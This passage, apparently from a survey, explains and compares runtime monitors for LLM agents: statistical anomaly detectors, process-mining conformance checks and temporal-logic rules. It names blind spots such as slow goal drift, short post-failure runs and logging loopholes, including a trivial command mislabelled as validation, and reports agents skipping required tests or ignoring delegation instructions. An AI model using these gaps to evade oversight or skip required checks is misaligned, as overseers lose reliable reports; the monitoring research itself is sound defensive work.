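No value of zₜ exceeds 1.6, a level that a healthy run might also reach occasionally. The sum still crosses the threshold at step 9 because five such values occur in a row. If the run had ended at step 8, three steps after the failure began, the monitor would not have raised an alarm.

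Dubey's monitor keeps separate sums for the text, the uncertainty and the action, and compares the largest of the three with a threshold. In a single sum, a change in the four uncertainty numbers would be hard to detect among the other 39. In simulated data, keeping the sums separate mattered more than the choice of network, and a GRU with separate sums did better than the echo-state network. To set the threshold, Dubey takes the highest sum from each of a set of healthy runs and picks a value that only a chosen share, such as 5%, of those sums exceed.

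### Which failures the monitor detects

Dubey planted failures in runs by small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how detection rates varied across nine collections of runs, not all of which contained every type of failure.

| Planted failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48% to 100% |
| Cascading tool errors | 17% to 100% (at least 55% in seven of nine collections) |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66% to 86% in four of five collections |
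| Malformed data in a tool's result | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document in a tool's result | 0% to 20% |

The monitor is good at detecting failures that change the agent's behaviour, but poor at detecting those that affect only the content. For example, an agent that receives the wrong document may process it as usual. Adding nine features that compare each result with the query and check its format raised the detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59%. The monitor still cannot detect a wrong but plausible number without an outside reference.

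None of these planted failures is a stall of varied, sensible-looking steps. The closest case is probably slow goal drift, in which the agent gradually moves away from its task. Every monitor Dubey tested that relied on surprise at each step missed it, because zₜ stays below κ and the sum never grows if every step is close to what a healthy agent might do next. Dubey's monitor is therefore better evidence that a program can detect loops without a rule for repetition than that it can detect stalls in general.

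Detection also depends on how many steps follow the start of the failure. Across 1,002 planted failures, Dubey compared the monitor with a simpler one that measures how unusual each step is but has no memory. Memory raised the detection rate by 9 percentage points when at most three steps followed the start, and by 40 points when nine or more did. The monitor caught 57% of failures in one collection of Qwen runs and 38% in a matching collection from Gemini, where failed runs ended sooner. Among failures with similar numbers of remaining steps, the rates were 56% for Qwen and 53% for Gemini.

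This dependence was a serious problem on AFTraj-2K, a dataset that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built for their own monitor, *AgentForesight*. On 1,111 healthy and 771 failed runs from the dataset, Dubey's monitor had an AUROC of 0.745, which means that a randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen healthy run about three times in four (chance would be half the time). But with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected only 4.8% of the failures, about as many as flagging a random 5% of runs would have caught.

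Both figures can be true because AUROC compares every failed run with every healthy one, while the detection rate depends only on the runs with the highest scores. Suppose 75 of 100 healthy runs score below 5 and the other 25 score above 10, while 100 failed runs all score between 6 and 8. A failed run outscores a healthy one in 75% of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. But to keep false alarms at 5%, the threshold has to be above 10, so the monitor detects none of the failed runs.

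The real scores overlap less neatly, but the cause is probably similar. In AFTraj-2K, 61% of the failed runs end within three steps of the error, and the monitor detected none of these. One or two surprising steps can raise the sum above that of most healthy runs but still leave it below the threshold. The monitor detected 51% of the failures with at least nine steps left after the error, but only 53 of the 771 failures had that many.

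On another outside dataset, ATBench, the AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.779, but the monitor detected 31% of the unsafe runs. So AUROC is a poor guide to how many failures a monitor will catch in use. Moving a monitor to a new deployment also causes problems with false alarms.

The monitor's main advantage is that it extracts the features and scores a step in less than a millisecond total, without calling a language model.

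### Learning from failed runs and from plans

Four other monitors from 2026 use different training data. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani) also learned only from good examples, but these were plans rather than complete records of runs. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues) learned from runs with known final outcomes. *AgentForesight* (Zhang and colleagues) and *TrajAD* (Liu and colleagues) use language models trained on runs with labelled errors. The results in the table come from different tests, so they don't show which monitor is best.

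| Monitor | Data | Main result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 5,752 good plans for training | F1 of 0.88 to 0.94 on plans with planted errors | 32 milliseconds per plan on a graphics processor |
| PrefixGuard | About 62,000 runs with known outcomes, 70% of them for training | Recall of 56% to 93% with a 10% target for false alarms | 2 minutes to about 2 hours of training; no language-model call to score a step |
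| AgentForesight | About 2,300 runs, with the decisive error labelled in failed ones | Correct step in 59.5% of failed runs; 2.4% false alarms | Training on two H200 processors; one call to a 7-billion-parameter model per step |
| TrajAD | 63,484 runs, half with a planted anomaly | F1 of 82%, averaged over healthy and faulty runs; exact step in 54% | Training on one A100 processor; one call to a 4-billion-parameter model per check |

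Trajectory Guard compresses a plan into a short list of numbers, then reconstructs the plan from them. A poor reconstruction suggests that the steps don't fit together. Trajectory Guard also learns to match plans with their tasks, so that a sensible plan for the wrong task looks anomalous. Advani chose the alarm threshold using errors that GPT-5 had inserted, so the method does use some examples of failure.

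On two outside collections of real failures and attacks, Trajectory Guard had a recall of 86% on one and 92% on the other. Neither collection contains healthy runs, so the false-alarm rate could still be high. The F1 score also fell from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of eleven or more. For stalls, the bigger problem is that the training plans list actions without observations, which a monitor needs to detect that the actions have stopped achieving anything.

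PrefixGuard reads both. It sorts each step into one of 16 or 32 categories, which it learns during training, and a GRU estimates the probability that the run will end in failure within the next H steps. The training label for step t of a run with T steps is

pₜ = 1 if the run failed and T − t ≤ H, and pₜ = 0 otherwise.

With H = 3, only the last four steps of a failed run count as dangerous. If an agent stalls at step 10 and gives up at step 40, training treats steps 10 to 36 as safe. With H = infinity, every step of a failed run counts as dangerous, including the sound steps before anything went wrong.

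This choice affects how early the alarm comes. On Terminal-Bench, the version with H = 3 caught 96% of failures, with an average of 22% of the run left. The version with infinite H caught 88%, with 62% left. Recall alone can be misleading, because one of the older methods that Huang and colleagues used for comparison caught every failed run on three of the four benchmarks, but only when 4% to 8% of the run was left.

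Some of PrefixGuard's early warnings may have little to do with stalls. Every task in the test set also appears in the training set, so the monitor could learn that certain tasks usually end in failure. Huang and colleagues have not yet measured how well it works on new tasks or new agents.

AgentForesight looks for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction could have led to success. Zhang and colleagues trained it on pairs of opening segments of runs, one that stops just before this error and one that includes it. The model had to let the first continue and raise an alarm on the second. Further training rewarded it for identifying the right step and, in systems with several agents, the agent responsible.

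Because AgentForesight reads the content, it can flag the mistake itself, whereas Dubey's monitor can raise an alarm only after unusual behaviour builds up. This probably explains much of the difference between their results on AFTraj-2K. AgentForesight was also trained on other runs from that dataset. Its low false-alarm rate may not hold in practice, because Zhang and colleagues kept only very clean runs as healthy examples, removing those with invalid tool calls or incoherent steps, and real successful runs are often messier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without special training, found the right step almost as often as AgentForesight (54%) but raised false alarms on 43% of the healthy runs.

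TrajAD comes closest to learning about stalls directly. Liu and colleagues created about a third of its faulty training runs by inserting a loop or a plausible but useless detour into an expert's run. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model often noticed that something was wrong but located the error correctly only 5.5% of the time. The trained model still detected errors well on a type of task left out of training, though its accuracy at locating them exactly dropped to 38%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that complex reasoning is often hard to distinguish from a redundant loop. An inserted detour is also easier to detect than a natural stall, because the rest of the run shows what efficient work on that task looks like. If an agent has misdiagnosed a bug from the start, its run has no efficient work to compare against.

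## How does conformance checking find a missing step?

Conformance checking compares recorded runs with a reference model, which describes the steps that should be there, and finds steps that are missing, extra or in the wrong place. A monitor needs such a description to detect that a test is missing. When an agent skips a check, a repetition detector has nothing to match, and a statistical monitor may find nothing unusual, because reading a file, editing it and submitting the result is an ordinary sequence.

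Conformance checking comes from process mining, a family of methods that use the records kept by an organisation's software to work out how it actually handles its orders or insurance claims. Those records form an event log. Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* that each event in the log has an activity, a time and a case, such as one customer's order. The events of one case, in order, form a trace.

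For an agent, one run is one case and each tool call becomes an event. The February example then has the trace

Read, Edit, Test, Edit, Test, Edit, Submit.

A simple reference model for this task is "read, then edit and test one or more times, then submit", or in short

Read (Edit Test)⁺ Submit.

The run doesn't fit because no test follows the third edit. A yes-or-no comparison would show that it doesn't fit, but not which step is missing or how far the run is from a correct one.

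### Checking rules and moving tokens

Rule-based checking splits the model into separate rules and checks the run against each one. A cardinality rule limits how often an activity may occur, such as "submit exactly once". A response rule requires one activity to follow another, such as "after every edit, the agent must run a test at some point". The February run satisfies the first rule but breaks the second at step 6. Fitness measures how well a run conforms to the model, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model yields four such rules and the run breaks one, its fitness is 0.75.

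The result is easy to interpret, but the rules can be looser than the model. An agent that makes two edits and then tests them together satisfies the response rule, although the model requires a test after each edit.

Token replay moves a token through the model to mark how far the run has got. The February model has five places: start, ready to edit, untested edit, tested, and finished. Reading the file moves the token to "ready to edit", an edit moves it to "untested edit", and a test moves it to "tested". From there the agent may edit again or submit.

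After step 6 the token is on "untested edit", but submitting requires a token on "tested". The program adds the missing token so that the replay can continue, and the old token is still on "untested edit" at the end. Together, the missing token and the remaining token show where the run went wrong. Fitness compares them with all the tokens that the replay produced and consumed. This replay produced eight tokens and consumed eight, counting the start and the end, so fitness is 1 − 2/16, or about 0.88.

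### Alignment

The usual method today is alignment, which searches for the complete run of the process model that is closest to the recorded trace. *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis*, by van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen, defines an alignment as a sequence of moves. A synchronous move is a step that appears in both the trace and the model's run. A log move is a step that appears only in the trace, so the agent did something extra. A model move is a step that appears only in the model's run, so a required step is missing from the trace.

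Under the standard costs, a synchronous move costs 0, and a log move or a model move costs 1. The cost of an alignment is the sum of its moves' costs, and the program searches for the lowest-cost alignment with any run that the model allows. For the February run, two alignments tie for the lowest cost. A dash means that the log or the model has no move at that step.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
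|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First alignment:** trace | Read | Edit | Test | Edit | Test | Edit | – | Submit |
| model | Read | Edit | Test | Edit | Test | Edit | Test | Submit |
| **Second alignment:** trace | Read | Edit | Test | Edit | Test | Edit | Submit | |
| model | Read | Edit | Test | Edit | Test | – | Submit | |

The first alignment adds a test before the submission, and the second removes the last edit. Both cost 1.

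To turn the cost into a score, the program divides it by the cost of the worst case, in which the trace and the model never move together. Every recorded event is then a log move, and the program adds the shortest possible run of the model as model moves. With standard costs, the fitness of a trace is

fitness = 1 − c / (n + m),

where c is the cost of the cheapest alignment, n is the number of recorded events and m is the length of the model's shortest run. The February trace has seven events and the shortest run (Read, Edit, Test, Submit) has four steps, so the worst case costs 11. Fitness is 1 − 1/11, or about 0.91.

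Finding the alignment with the lowest total penalty is a shortest-path problem. Each point combines a position in the trace with a state of the model, and each move from one point to another has a penalty. The February run has eight positions (before the first event and after each of the seven) and the model has five states, so there are only 40 points to search.

The map grows quickly if the model allows several activities to happen in any order. Ten checks that an agent may run in any order have 1,024 combinations of finished and unfinished checks. Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026) prove in *Computational Complexity of Alignments* that the problem is NP-complete even for some simple classes of model, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. They also prove that it can be solved in polynomial time for models that need only one token, like the February model. Speed is therefore not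 much of a concern when monitoring a plain edit-and-test procedure.

### Why the score is a poor alarm

The fitness is high, at 0.91, even though the agent skipped the one step that would have shown whether its final edit worked. A longer run with the same omission would score even higher. If an agent completed twenty rounds of editing and testing, then made one more edit and submitted it untested, the trace would have 43 events and a fitness of 0.98. The omission is just as serious, but it lowers the score less because the agent performed more steps correctly.

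A high total fitness score can also hide important differences in business data. Van der Aalst and colleagues compare 1,391 reimbursement requests with a model that allows a single sequence of steps, ending in rejection. Only 455 requests follow that sequence, and the model has no step for paying a claim. Its fitness is still 0.8, because most requests share most of the steps. An alarm should therefore depend on which step is missing, and the total score is better suited to comparing large groups of runs.

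The tie between the two alignments causes a different problem. Many programs return only one optimal alignment. If a program returns the second, an engineer who searches the results for missing tests won't find this run, because the program lists it under surplus edits. Both descriptions are logically valid, since the run would also have conformed if the agent had stopped after step 5. But the test was still failing then, so removing the last edit would hardly have improved the run.

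Costs can be unequal, and van der Aalst and colleagues suggest that skipping a payment might have a higher cost than skipping a minor check. If only the cost of a missing test were raised to 5, the lowest-cost alignment would remove the edit at a cost of 1, and the result would no longer show the missing test. A surplus edit would need a still higher cost, say 6. The lowest-cost alignment would then show the missing test, and fitness would fall to 1 − 5/30, or about 0.83.

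A cleaner solution is to treat "test passed" and "test failed" as different activities and require a passed test before submission:

Read (Edit Failed-test)\* Edit Passed-test Submit,

where the asterisk means any number of times, including none. Adding a passed test still repairs the February run for 1, but removing the last edit no longer does, because the run would then end with a failed test. The tie disappears without any adjustment of costs.

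Neither version of the model can detect an unproductive loop. An agent could edit and test two hundred times, get the same failure each time until a lucky final edit, and still have a perfect fitness of 1. The original model ignores test results, so the fitness would be 1 even if the last test failed too. A cardinality rule could limit the number of rounds, but it would only be another step cap. Detecting loops still requires comparing the observations, as the repetition detectors do.

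### Turning tool calls into activities

Conformance checking needs labels such as "Edit" and "Test", but a trajectory contains raw commands and text. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes this problem for agents that talk to customers. Such an agent may ask for confirmation in many ways, and all of them need the same label, "request confirmation", before any comparison makes sense.

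Coding agents are difficult to check because one command can serve several purposes. An agent may run Python to reproduce a bug before fixing it, or to check the fix afterwards. Liu, Chen and colleagues, whose live monitor blocks unvalidated submissions, handle this with Graphectory, which represents a trajectory as a graph with a node for each distinct action. One set of edges shows the order of the agent's actions. Another shows how the locations it visited are related, for example that a file is in a particular directory.

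The program also assigns each action to one of three phases: localisation (finding the fault), patching (changing the code) or validation (checking the change). Two of the researchers and GPT-5 independently labelled the available actions to draw up the rules, and the researchers settled any disagreements. Some actions always belong to one phase. The phase of the others depends on whether the file is a test file and whether the agent has already patched anything.

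| Action | Before the first patch | After the first patch |
|---|---|---|
| Create or change a test file | Localisation | Validation |
| Create or change another file | Patching | Patching |
| Search or read a test file | Localisation | Validation |
| Search or read another file | Localisation | Localisation |
| Run Python or a test program | Localisation | Validation |

Actions that fit no phase, such as submitting, get the label "general". The rules are fast and always give the same result, but they define "validation" loosely. After the first patch, reading a test file or running any Python command counts as validation.

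The program then writes the phases as a string of letters, with a subscript counting consecutive actions in the same phase. For the two successful runs on the same Django bug (django-10973), the string is L₅P₅LPV for the run that included a test before submission and L₆P for the run that didn't.

Liu, Chen and colleagues test for plan violations by comparing the order of an agent's phases with the procedure in its instructions, here L, P, V. An agent may return to an earlier phase, but it violates the plan if it skips a phase or starts with the wrong one. The first Django run therefore complies and the second doesn't. The repeated failed edits in the first run aren't violations, for the same reason that endless edit-and-test rounds fit the February model.

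The February run becomes LPVPVP. All three phases occur in the right order and the rule allows returns, so the run apparently complies, even though its last edit is untested. Alignment finds the omission because the stricter model requires a test after every edit, while the phase test only requires validation at some point. A simple improvement to the phase test would be to look at the last letter, since a string that ends in P means the agent changed the code and never checked it again.

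### What Graphectory showed on 4,000 runs

Liu, Chen and colleagues applied the method to two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Each agent attempted 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, with each of four language models. The automated analysis of all 4,000 runs took less than four minutes.

The last letter does seem informative. Successful runs almost always ended in validation, while failed runs often ended in localisation or patching. For SWE-agent with Devstral-Small, a small coding model, the most common pattern in successful runs on easy tasks was one pass through localisation, patching and validation. In failed runs on hard tasks, the most common pattern was localisation followed by four alternations between patching and validation.

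The team also measured the size of each graph, the number of times the agent repeated an earlier action and the length of these repetitions. Failed runs generally had larger graphs and more repetitions. Most of these differences were statistically significant for three of the models, but the measures didn't separate success from failure for Claude Sonnet 4. This model explored widely and tested its patches several times whether or not it succeeded, so its successful runs looked as complicated as its failures. It was the strongest of the four models, and also showed more of the patterns that the team had classed as inefficient. Today's models are much stronger, so a monitor that flags long or repetitive runs may work poorly on them.

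The researchers sampled 15% of the graphs, half from successful runs and half from failed ones, to decide which repetitions were wasteful. An automatic search flagged suspicious passages, such as long cycles or many actions in one phase, and people then inspected them. They identified nine wasteful patterns. Four occurred during localisation, such as repeatedly reading overlapping parts of the same file. Five occurred during patching, including failed edits to the same file and edits that replaced a piece of text with itself.

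None of the passages flagged during validation was wasteful. This supports the distinction between loops and productive repetition, and suggests that repeated actions should raise an alarm sooner when the agent is searching or editing than when it is testing. However, the finding comes from only two agents and one kind of task.

### Measuring compliance with a plan

A yes-or-no test for violations treats a run that skips one phase like a run that ignores the whole plan. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, therefore built a graded score on top of Graphectory. Their standard plan has four phases: navigate the code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. The score combines three fractions:

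- coverage: the share of planned phases that occur at least once;
- order: the share of planned phases whose first occurrences are in the right order;
- fidelity: the number of planned phases divided by the number of all phases, planned or not, that the plan and the run contain between them.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three fractions, (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3), so one low fraction lowers the whole score. An agent that navigates, patches and submits has a coverage of 2/4, an order of 2/4 and a fidelity of 1, which gives 0.63.

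The order score uses only the first occurrence of each step, so it also misses a last edit that was never tested. An agent that navigates, reproduces the bug, patches, validates, patches again and submits gets a perfect score of 1.

The score also depends heavily on how steps are labeled. *From Plan to Action* counts running a test as validation only if the agent wrote the test. Running the project's existing tests is a separate activity outside the standard plan. If the test in the February run came with the project, the run would have neither reproduction nor validation and would score about 0.58 for the same work, even though it passes the phase test of the earlier Graphectory study. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection of tasks, agents often validated with existing tests, so a low score there can mean only that the agent checked its work that way.

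Two of the researchers tested the labels by classifying 320 actions by hand. Their labels matched the program's almost perfectly (kappa of 0.99, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But the sample contained only the first action of each planned phase, so it is weak evidence about actions the program wrongly left out of the plan.

The team analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four models and eight versions of the plan. Under the standard plan, three of the four models tended to skip reproducing the bug. With Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference, and with GPT-5 mini the failed runs followed the plan slightly more closely, though that difference could be chance. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs, where the issue description already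 contained enough information, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

Removing the plan from the instructions reduced every model's success rate, so the plan was useful. Yet each model also solved 11 to 34 tasks that it had failed with the plan. Much of this was random variation between runs, and only 4 to 16 tasks per model remained when the researchers kept those with consistent results. In these, the agent had followed the instruction to reproduce the bug but written an incorrect test, which led it into a loop of patching the code without ever getting the test to pass. Without the instruction, it skipped the test and produced a correct patch, which it may partly have remembered from its training data. A conformance checker would have rated the failed run higher because that run followed the prescribed procedure.

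### Agents in business processes

Process mining has mature software for ordinary business records, and the same software can analyze agents' logs if they have the right format. *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) describes such a format, developed at the business software company SAP. The format records each user request, model call, tool call and handover between agents as an event, along with details such as the cost of a model call, the tool's arguments and the model's reasoning, if available. It follows an existing standard for event logs, so companies don't need new analysis programs.

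The team tried it on a simulated coffee shop in which four agents, all running GPT-4.1, took orders, managed stock, made drinks and handled complaints. Eighteen people from industry used the system for an hour and produced 371 cases, including failures the researchers had deliberately induced. When the team compared the cases with the specification, they found that the order agent had omitted the step that calculates the total price. The barista agent had skipped its estimate of the preparation time and later remade an item, which the specification didn't provide for.

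The study also compared the steps taken in similar orders. In 13 cases the barista agent estimated the preparation time before making the drink, and in 4 it made the drink without an estimate. All 17 orders were completed, so checking only the final results would have shown no difference.

These results show that existing process-mining software can find skipped steps in agent logs, but Vu and colleagues report neither recall nor a false-alarm rate, so we can't tell how reliably it does so. They also point out that if a model's reasoning is unavailable, the log may show that an agent deviated but not why. For example, a price calculation could be missing because the model made a mistake or because an instruction was ambiguous, and each would need a different fix.

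### Where the reference model comes from

The researchers had a specification for the coffee shop. Coding agents often have a procedure in their system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer writes for the model. A language model can extract rules from these instructions. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a tool, AgentPex, that did this for 424 customer-service runs and found violations that outcome-based scores had missed.

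If there is no written procedure, a program can derive a process model from the runs, which process miners call discovery. The program records which activities follow which, and how often, then builds a model that can reproduce the observed sequences. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) applies discovery to agents by grouping model calls that share a system prompt into one node, so nobody has to define the steps by hand.

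Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, ran a small group of agents 290 times on the same sum, 1 + 2 − 3 \* 4/5. A manager agent was supposed to delegate the arithmetic to a calculator agent. The discovered process model showed that in most runs the manager used the arithmetic tools itself. In a few runs, the language model put parentheses around parts of the sum, which originally had none, so the calculator called a tool for evaluating them.

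Discovery finds such variations but can't determine which of them are wrong, because a discovered model describes what agents usually do. Since the manager broke its instructions in most runs, aligning new runs with the discovered model would make the violation look normal and might flag the runs in which the manager delegated properly. Similarly, if coding agents rarely test their work, skipping the test would become one of the routes in the model. Fournier and colleagues dealt with this problem in the manager's case by having a language model compare one branch of the discovered process with the agents' instructions.

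If there are too few runs, a rare but valid route may also be absent from the model and cause false alarms later. If a route occurs in a share p of all runs, the chance of not seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer therefore needs 299 runs of the same task, slightly more than the 290 in the experiment, to have a 95% chance of seeing a route that occurs in 1% of runs.

A discovered model can also be too loose or too strict. For the reimbursement log, van der Aalst and colleagues show one model that fits every case but would also accept five decisions in a row on the same request. Another model lists only the 21 observed sequences, so it rejects any new sequence, even a sensible one. Both have perfect fitness on the log, so fitness can't be used to choose between them.

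### Many valid routes

A common objection to conformance checking is that capable agents don't need a fixed procedure. Business processes are supposed to run the same way each time, but agents are useful partly because they adapt to the task. Vu and colleagues call variation an intrinsic property of agents, and Liu, Dehghan and colleagues conclude from their results that strict compliance is neither necessary nor always beneficial. Even the small February model is too rigid. It flags good practices such as changing two related functions and then testing both at once, or running the test before the first edit to see the bug.

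*Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) uses alignment during training to score a model's reasoning steps against those in a single reference solution. With such a narrow reference, a correct solution that uses a different method could score badly.

The objection is strong against models that prescribe a whole run, but much weaker against partial rules. "After the last edit, run a test before submitting" leaves the agent free to read, search, edit and experiment in any order. This rule catches the February run and the second Django run, and accepts both examples of good practice that the full model flags. *MANTRA* (2026) applies this approach to company procedures. Because different sequences of tool calls may be valid, it generates checks that every compliant run must satisfy, and a separate formal model of the procedure to validate those checks. *AgentLTL*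 (2026) also adapts conformance checking to tool calls. It uses temporal logic, which can express such rules exactly and apply them while the agent is still working.

Partial rules still require judgement. A correction to a comment may not need a test, so the rule needs an exception or it will cause false alarms. A partial rule also can't replace a full model when the exact order matters throughout, as it might in a medical or financial procedure. But for the usual question of whether a coding agent tested its final change, one well-chosen rule seems simpler and more useful than a fitness score.

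The result still depends on what the log records. If the project's software runs tests automatically after every edit and the trajectory doesn't record them, a conformance checker will report a missing test even though the tests ran. A checker can also miss a step that was skipped. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent can satisfy a formal rule by exploiting a loophole in the logging. For example, if an agent changed the February function and then ran a Python command to print today's date, Graphectory's labels would count that command as validation, even though it doesn't test the change.

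## How does a temporal-logic monitor judge a run while it is still going?

A temporal-logic monitor checks each new step against a rule about the order of events, and reports a violation once no later steps could satisfy the rule. Amir Pnueli introduced this kind of logic to computer science in 1977, for programs whose runs may never end. An agent's run ends, so the monitors described here use versions of it for finite sequences of steps.

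Formulas are built from facts that are true or false at each step. For a coding agent, these might be *edit* (the agent changed the code), *pass* (a test ran and passed), *fail* (a test ran and failed) and *submit*. The logical signs ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then") combine these facts, and temporal operators connect one step with others. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and i is the current step.

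| Operator | Name | True at step i if |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | always | φ is true at step i and at every later step |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at step i or at some later step |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some step j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i to j − 1 |
| φ S ψ | since | ψ is true at some step j ≤ i, and φ is true at every step from j + 1 to i |

"Later" extends only to the last step of the run, so "eventually a test passes" is false if the run ends without a pass. Unlike the first three operators, which refer to later steps, "since" refers to earlier ones. It suits a live monitor because those earlier steps are already in the log.

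### From a rule to a state machine

The partial rule recommended for conformance checking was "after the last edit, run a test before submitting". A slightly stricter version is "never submit unless a test has passed since the last edit":

G(submit → (¬edit S pass)).

The inner part, ¬edit S pass, is true if a test has passed and the agent has made no edit since. The whole formula requires this to be true whenever the agent submits.

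A monitor can check the rule without rereading the log. Let cₜ be the truth value of the inner part after step t. It starts as false, and each step updates it:

cₜ = passₜ ∨ (cₜ₋₁ ∧ ¬editₜ).

A passing test makes it true, an edit makes it false, and any other action leaves it unchanged. The monitor is therefore a state machine with three states.

| Current state | After an edit | After a passing test | After a submission | After anything else |
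|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not cleared (start) | Not cleared | Cleared | Violated | Not cleared |
| Cleared | Not cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The next table shows how the machine processes the February example. The last column shows what would have happened if the test at step 5 had passed.

| Step | Event | State | State if step 5 had passed |
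|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read | Not cleared | Not cleared |
| 2 | Edit | Not cleared | Not cleared |
| 3 | Failed test | Not cleared | Not cleared |
| 4 | Edit | Not cleared | Not cleared |
| 5 | Test | Not cleared | Cleared |
| 6 | Edit | Not cleared | Not cleared |
| 7 | Submit | Violated | Violated |

The last column shows why the rule needs "since". If the rule only required a pass at some point before submission, it would accept the second run, although the edit at step 6 may have broken the code again.

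As worded, the rule requires a passing test even if the agent submits without having edited anything. A test that fails after an earlier pass, with no edit in between, also doesn't cancel the clearance. If the developer wants such a failure to cancel it, the inner part of the formula becomes ¬(edit ∨ fail) S pass.

A monitor that blocks the submission must also be able to leave the "violated" state. Otherwise it would reject every later submission, even after the agent had run the missing test. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) therefore separates attempts from completed actions. The audit log keeps the rejected attempt, but the monitor judges the next request only by the actions that took effect. In the example, the monitor would return to "not cleared", and a passing test would clear the next submission.

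### Satisfied, violated or undecided

While a run is going, the monitor gives a rule one of three verdicts. The rule is satisfied if every continuation of the run would satisfy it, violated if every continuation would violate it, and undecided otherwise. In the February run, the rule is undecided up to step 6, because the agent could still run a passing test before submitting, or never submit. At step 7 the verdict becomes "violated", and no later step can change it.

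For most rules, a monitor can give only one of the two final verdicts, satisfied or violated, before the run ends. A rule of the form "always …" can usually be violated during the run but satisfied only at the end, since a later step might still break it. The first passing test permanently satisfies the rule "eventually a test passes", which can be violated only if the run ends without one.

This causes trouble with a rule that looks like a natural stall detector, "every failed test is eventually followed by a pass":

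G(fail → F pass).

If a rule says that a failed test must eventually be followed by a pass, an agent could fail the same test two hundred times and the verdict would still be "undecided", because the next test might pass. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) splits the undecided verdict in two, according to whether the rule would hold if the run stopped at that moment. After a failed test it would not, so the monitor can list a pass as still required. When the run ends, the provisional answer becomes final. A pass that is still required is not evidence of a stall, because every agent needs one right after a failed test.

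The solution is a deadline. Let F≤k φ mean that φ is true at the current step or within the next k steps. The rule becomes

G(fail → F≤k pass),

and the monitor can report a violation as soon as k steps have gone by without a pass. With k = 3, the failure at step 3 of the February run requires a pass by step 6. Step 6 is another edit, so the alarm comes one step before the submission.

With a deadline, the rule detects stalls without looking for repetition. It would catch the agent that makes forty pointless edits, which a detector that compares file states misses. But the deadline k is as hard to choose as in any other stall detector.

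Ferrando points out that a monitor measures deadlines in steps and counts only the events that reach it. In Ferrando's example, an agent may repair a system only if someone approved the repair within the last six steps and the agent saved a checkpoint within the last three. If a filter drops the diagnostic steps in between, an old approval can still fall within the six-step limit. The same effect could be useful in a stall detector. If the monitor counts only edits and tests, an agent can read unfamiliar code for as long as it needs without using up the deadline.

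### Rules about repeated calls need variables

Another weakness of the deadline rule is that any passing test satisfies it. An agent that fails the February test could meet the deadline by passing an unrelated test. The rule should require the same test to pass, but *fail* and *pass* don't record which test ran.

"Never make the same call with the same result three times" runs into the same problem. A developer could write a separate rule for each combination of call and result, but there is no limit to the possible combinations, and nobody knows in advance which ones will occur. First-order temporal logic solves this with variables. Let step(x, y) mean that the agent made call x and received result y, and let X mean "at the next step", so that X F means "at some strictly later step". The rule is then

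∀x ∀y G ¬(step(x, y) ∧ X F(step(x, y) ∧ X F step(x, y))).

In words, no combination of call and result may occur three times. This is Chen and colleagues' exact-match definition of a loop, except that the alarm comes at the third occurrence rather than the second. Adding a third variable for the state of the files would exempt tests that follow an edit. The stall rule for a particular test is similar: ∀x G(fail(x) → F≤k pass(x)).

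Monitoring a property with variables takes more memory. The state machine for submissions stores a single true-or-false value however long the run lasts, but a monitor for repeated calls has to keep a count for every distinct combination so far. For runs of a few hundred steps, that is a small table of hashes, much like those in the simple repetition detectors.

Xiao and colleagues use counters instead of variables in the formula. For example, their monitor counts how many times in a row the agent has called the same tool, and the formula compares that count with a limit. The state machine stays small, but these counters don't record the calls' arguments or results, so they have the same weakness as a simple read counter.

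### AgentLTL's language and score

*AgentLTL* provides a first-order temporal language for tool calls. Each step of the trace records the tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position. Built-in conditions test whether a call occurred, how often, with which arguments or results, and in what order relative to other calls. Developers can add their own conditions as ordinary functions. To check a rule about "every file", the program collects the file names in the trace and evaluates the rule once for each.

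The language has no "since", but a developer can express the February rule with "weak until", written W. It works like "until", except that the second event need never happen:

(¬submit W pass) ∧ G(edit → (¬submit W pass)).

The agent may not submit before the first passing test, or after any edit until a test passes again. This rule is equivalent to the version with "since".

Some of the shortcuts are weaker than they look because they check only the first call of a tool. "Before(test, submit)" compares the first test with the first submission, so one early test satisfies it even if the agent makes edits afterwards. The built-in deadline starts from a tool's first call, so it would miss a stall that begins with a later failed test. A developer who wants to monitor the whole run has to write the full formula.

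*AgentLTL* combines the verdicts on a completed run into a compliance score:

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules).

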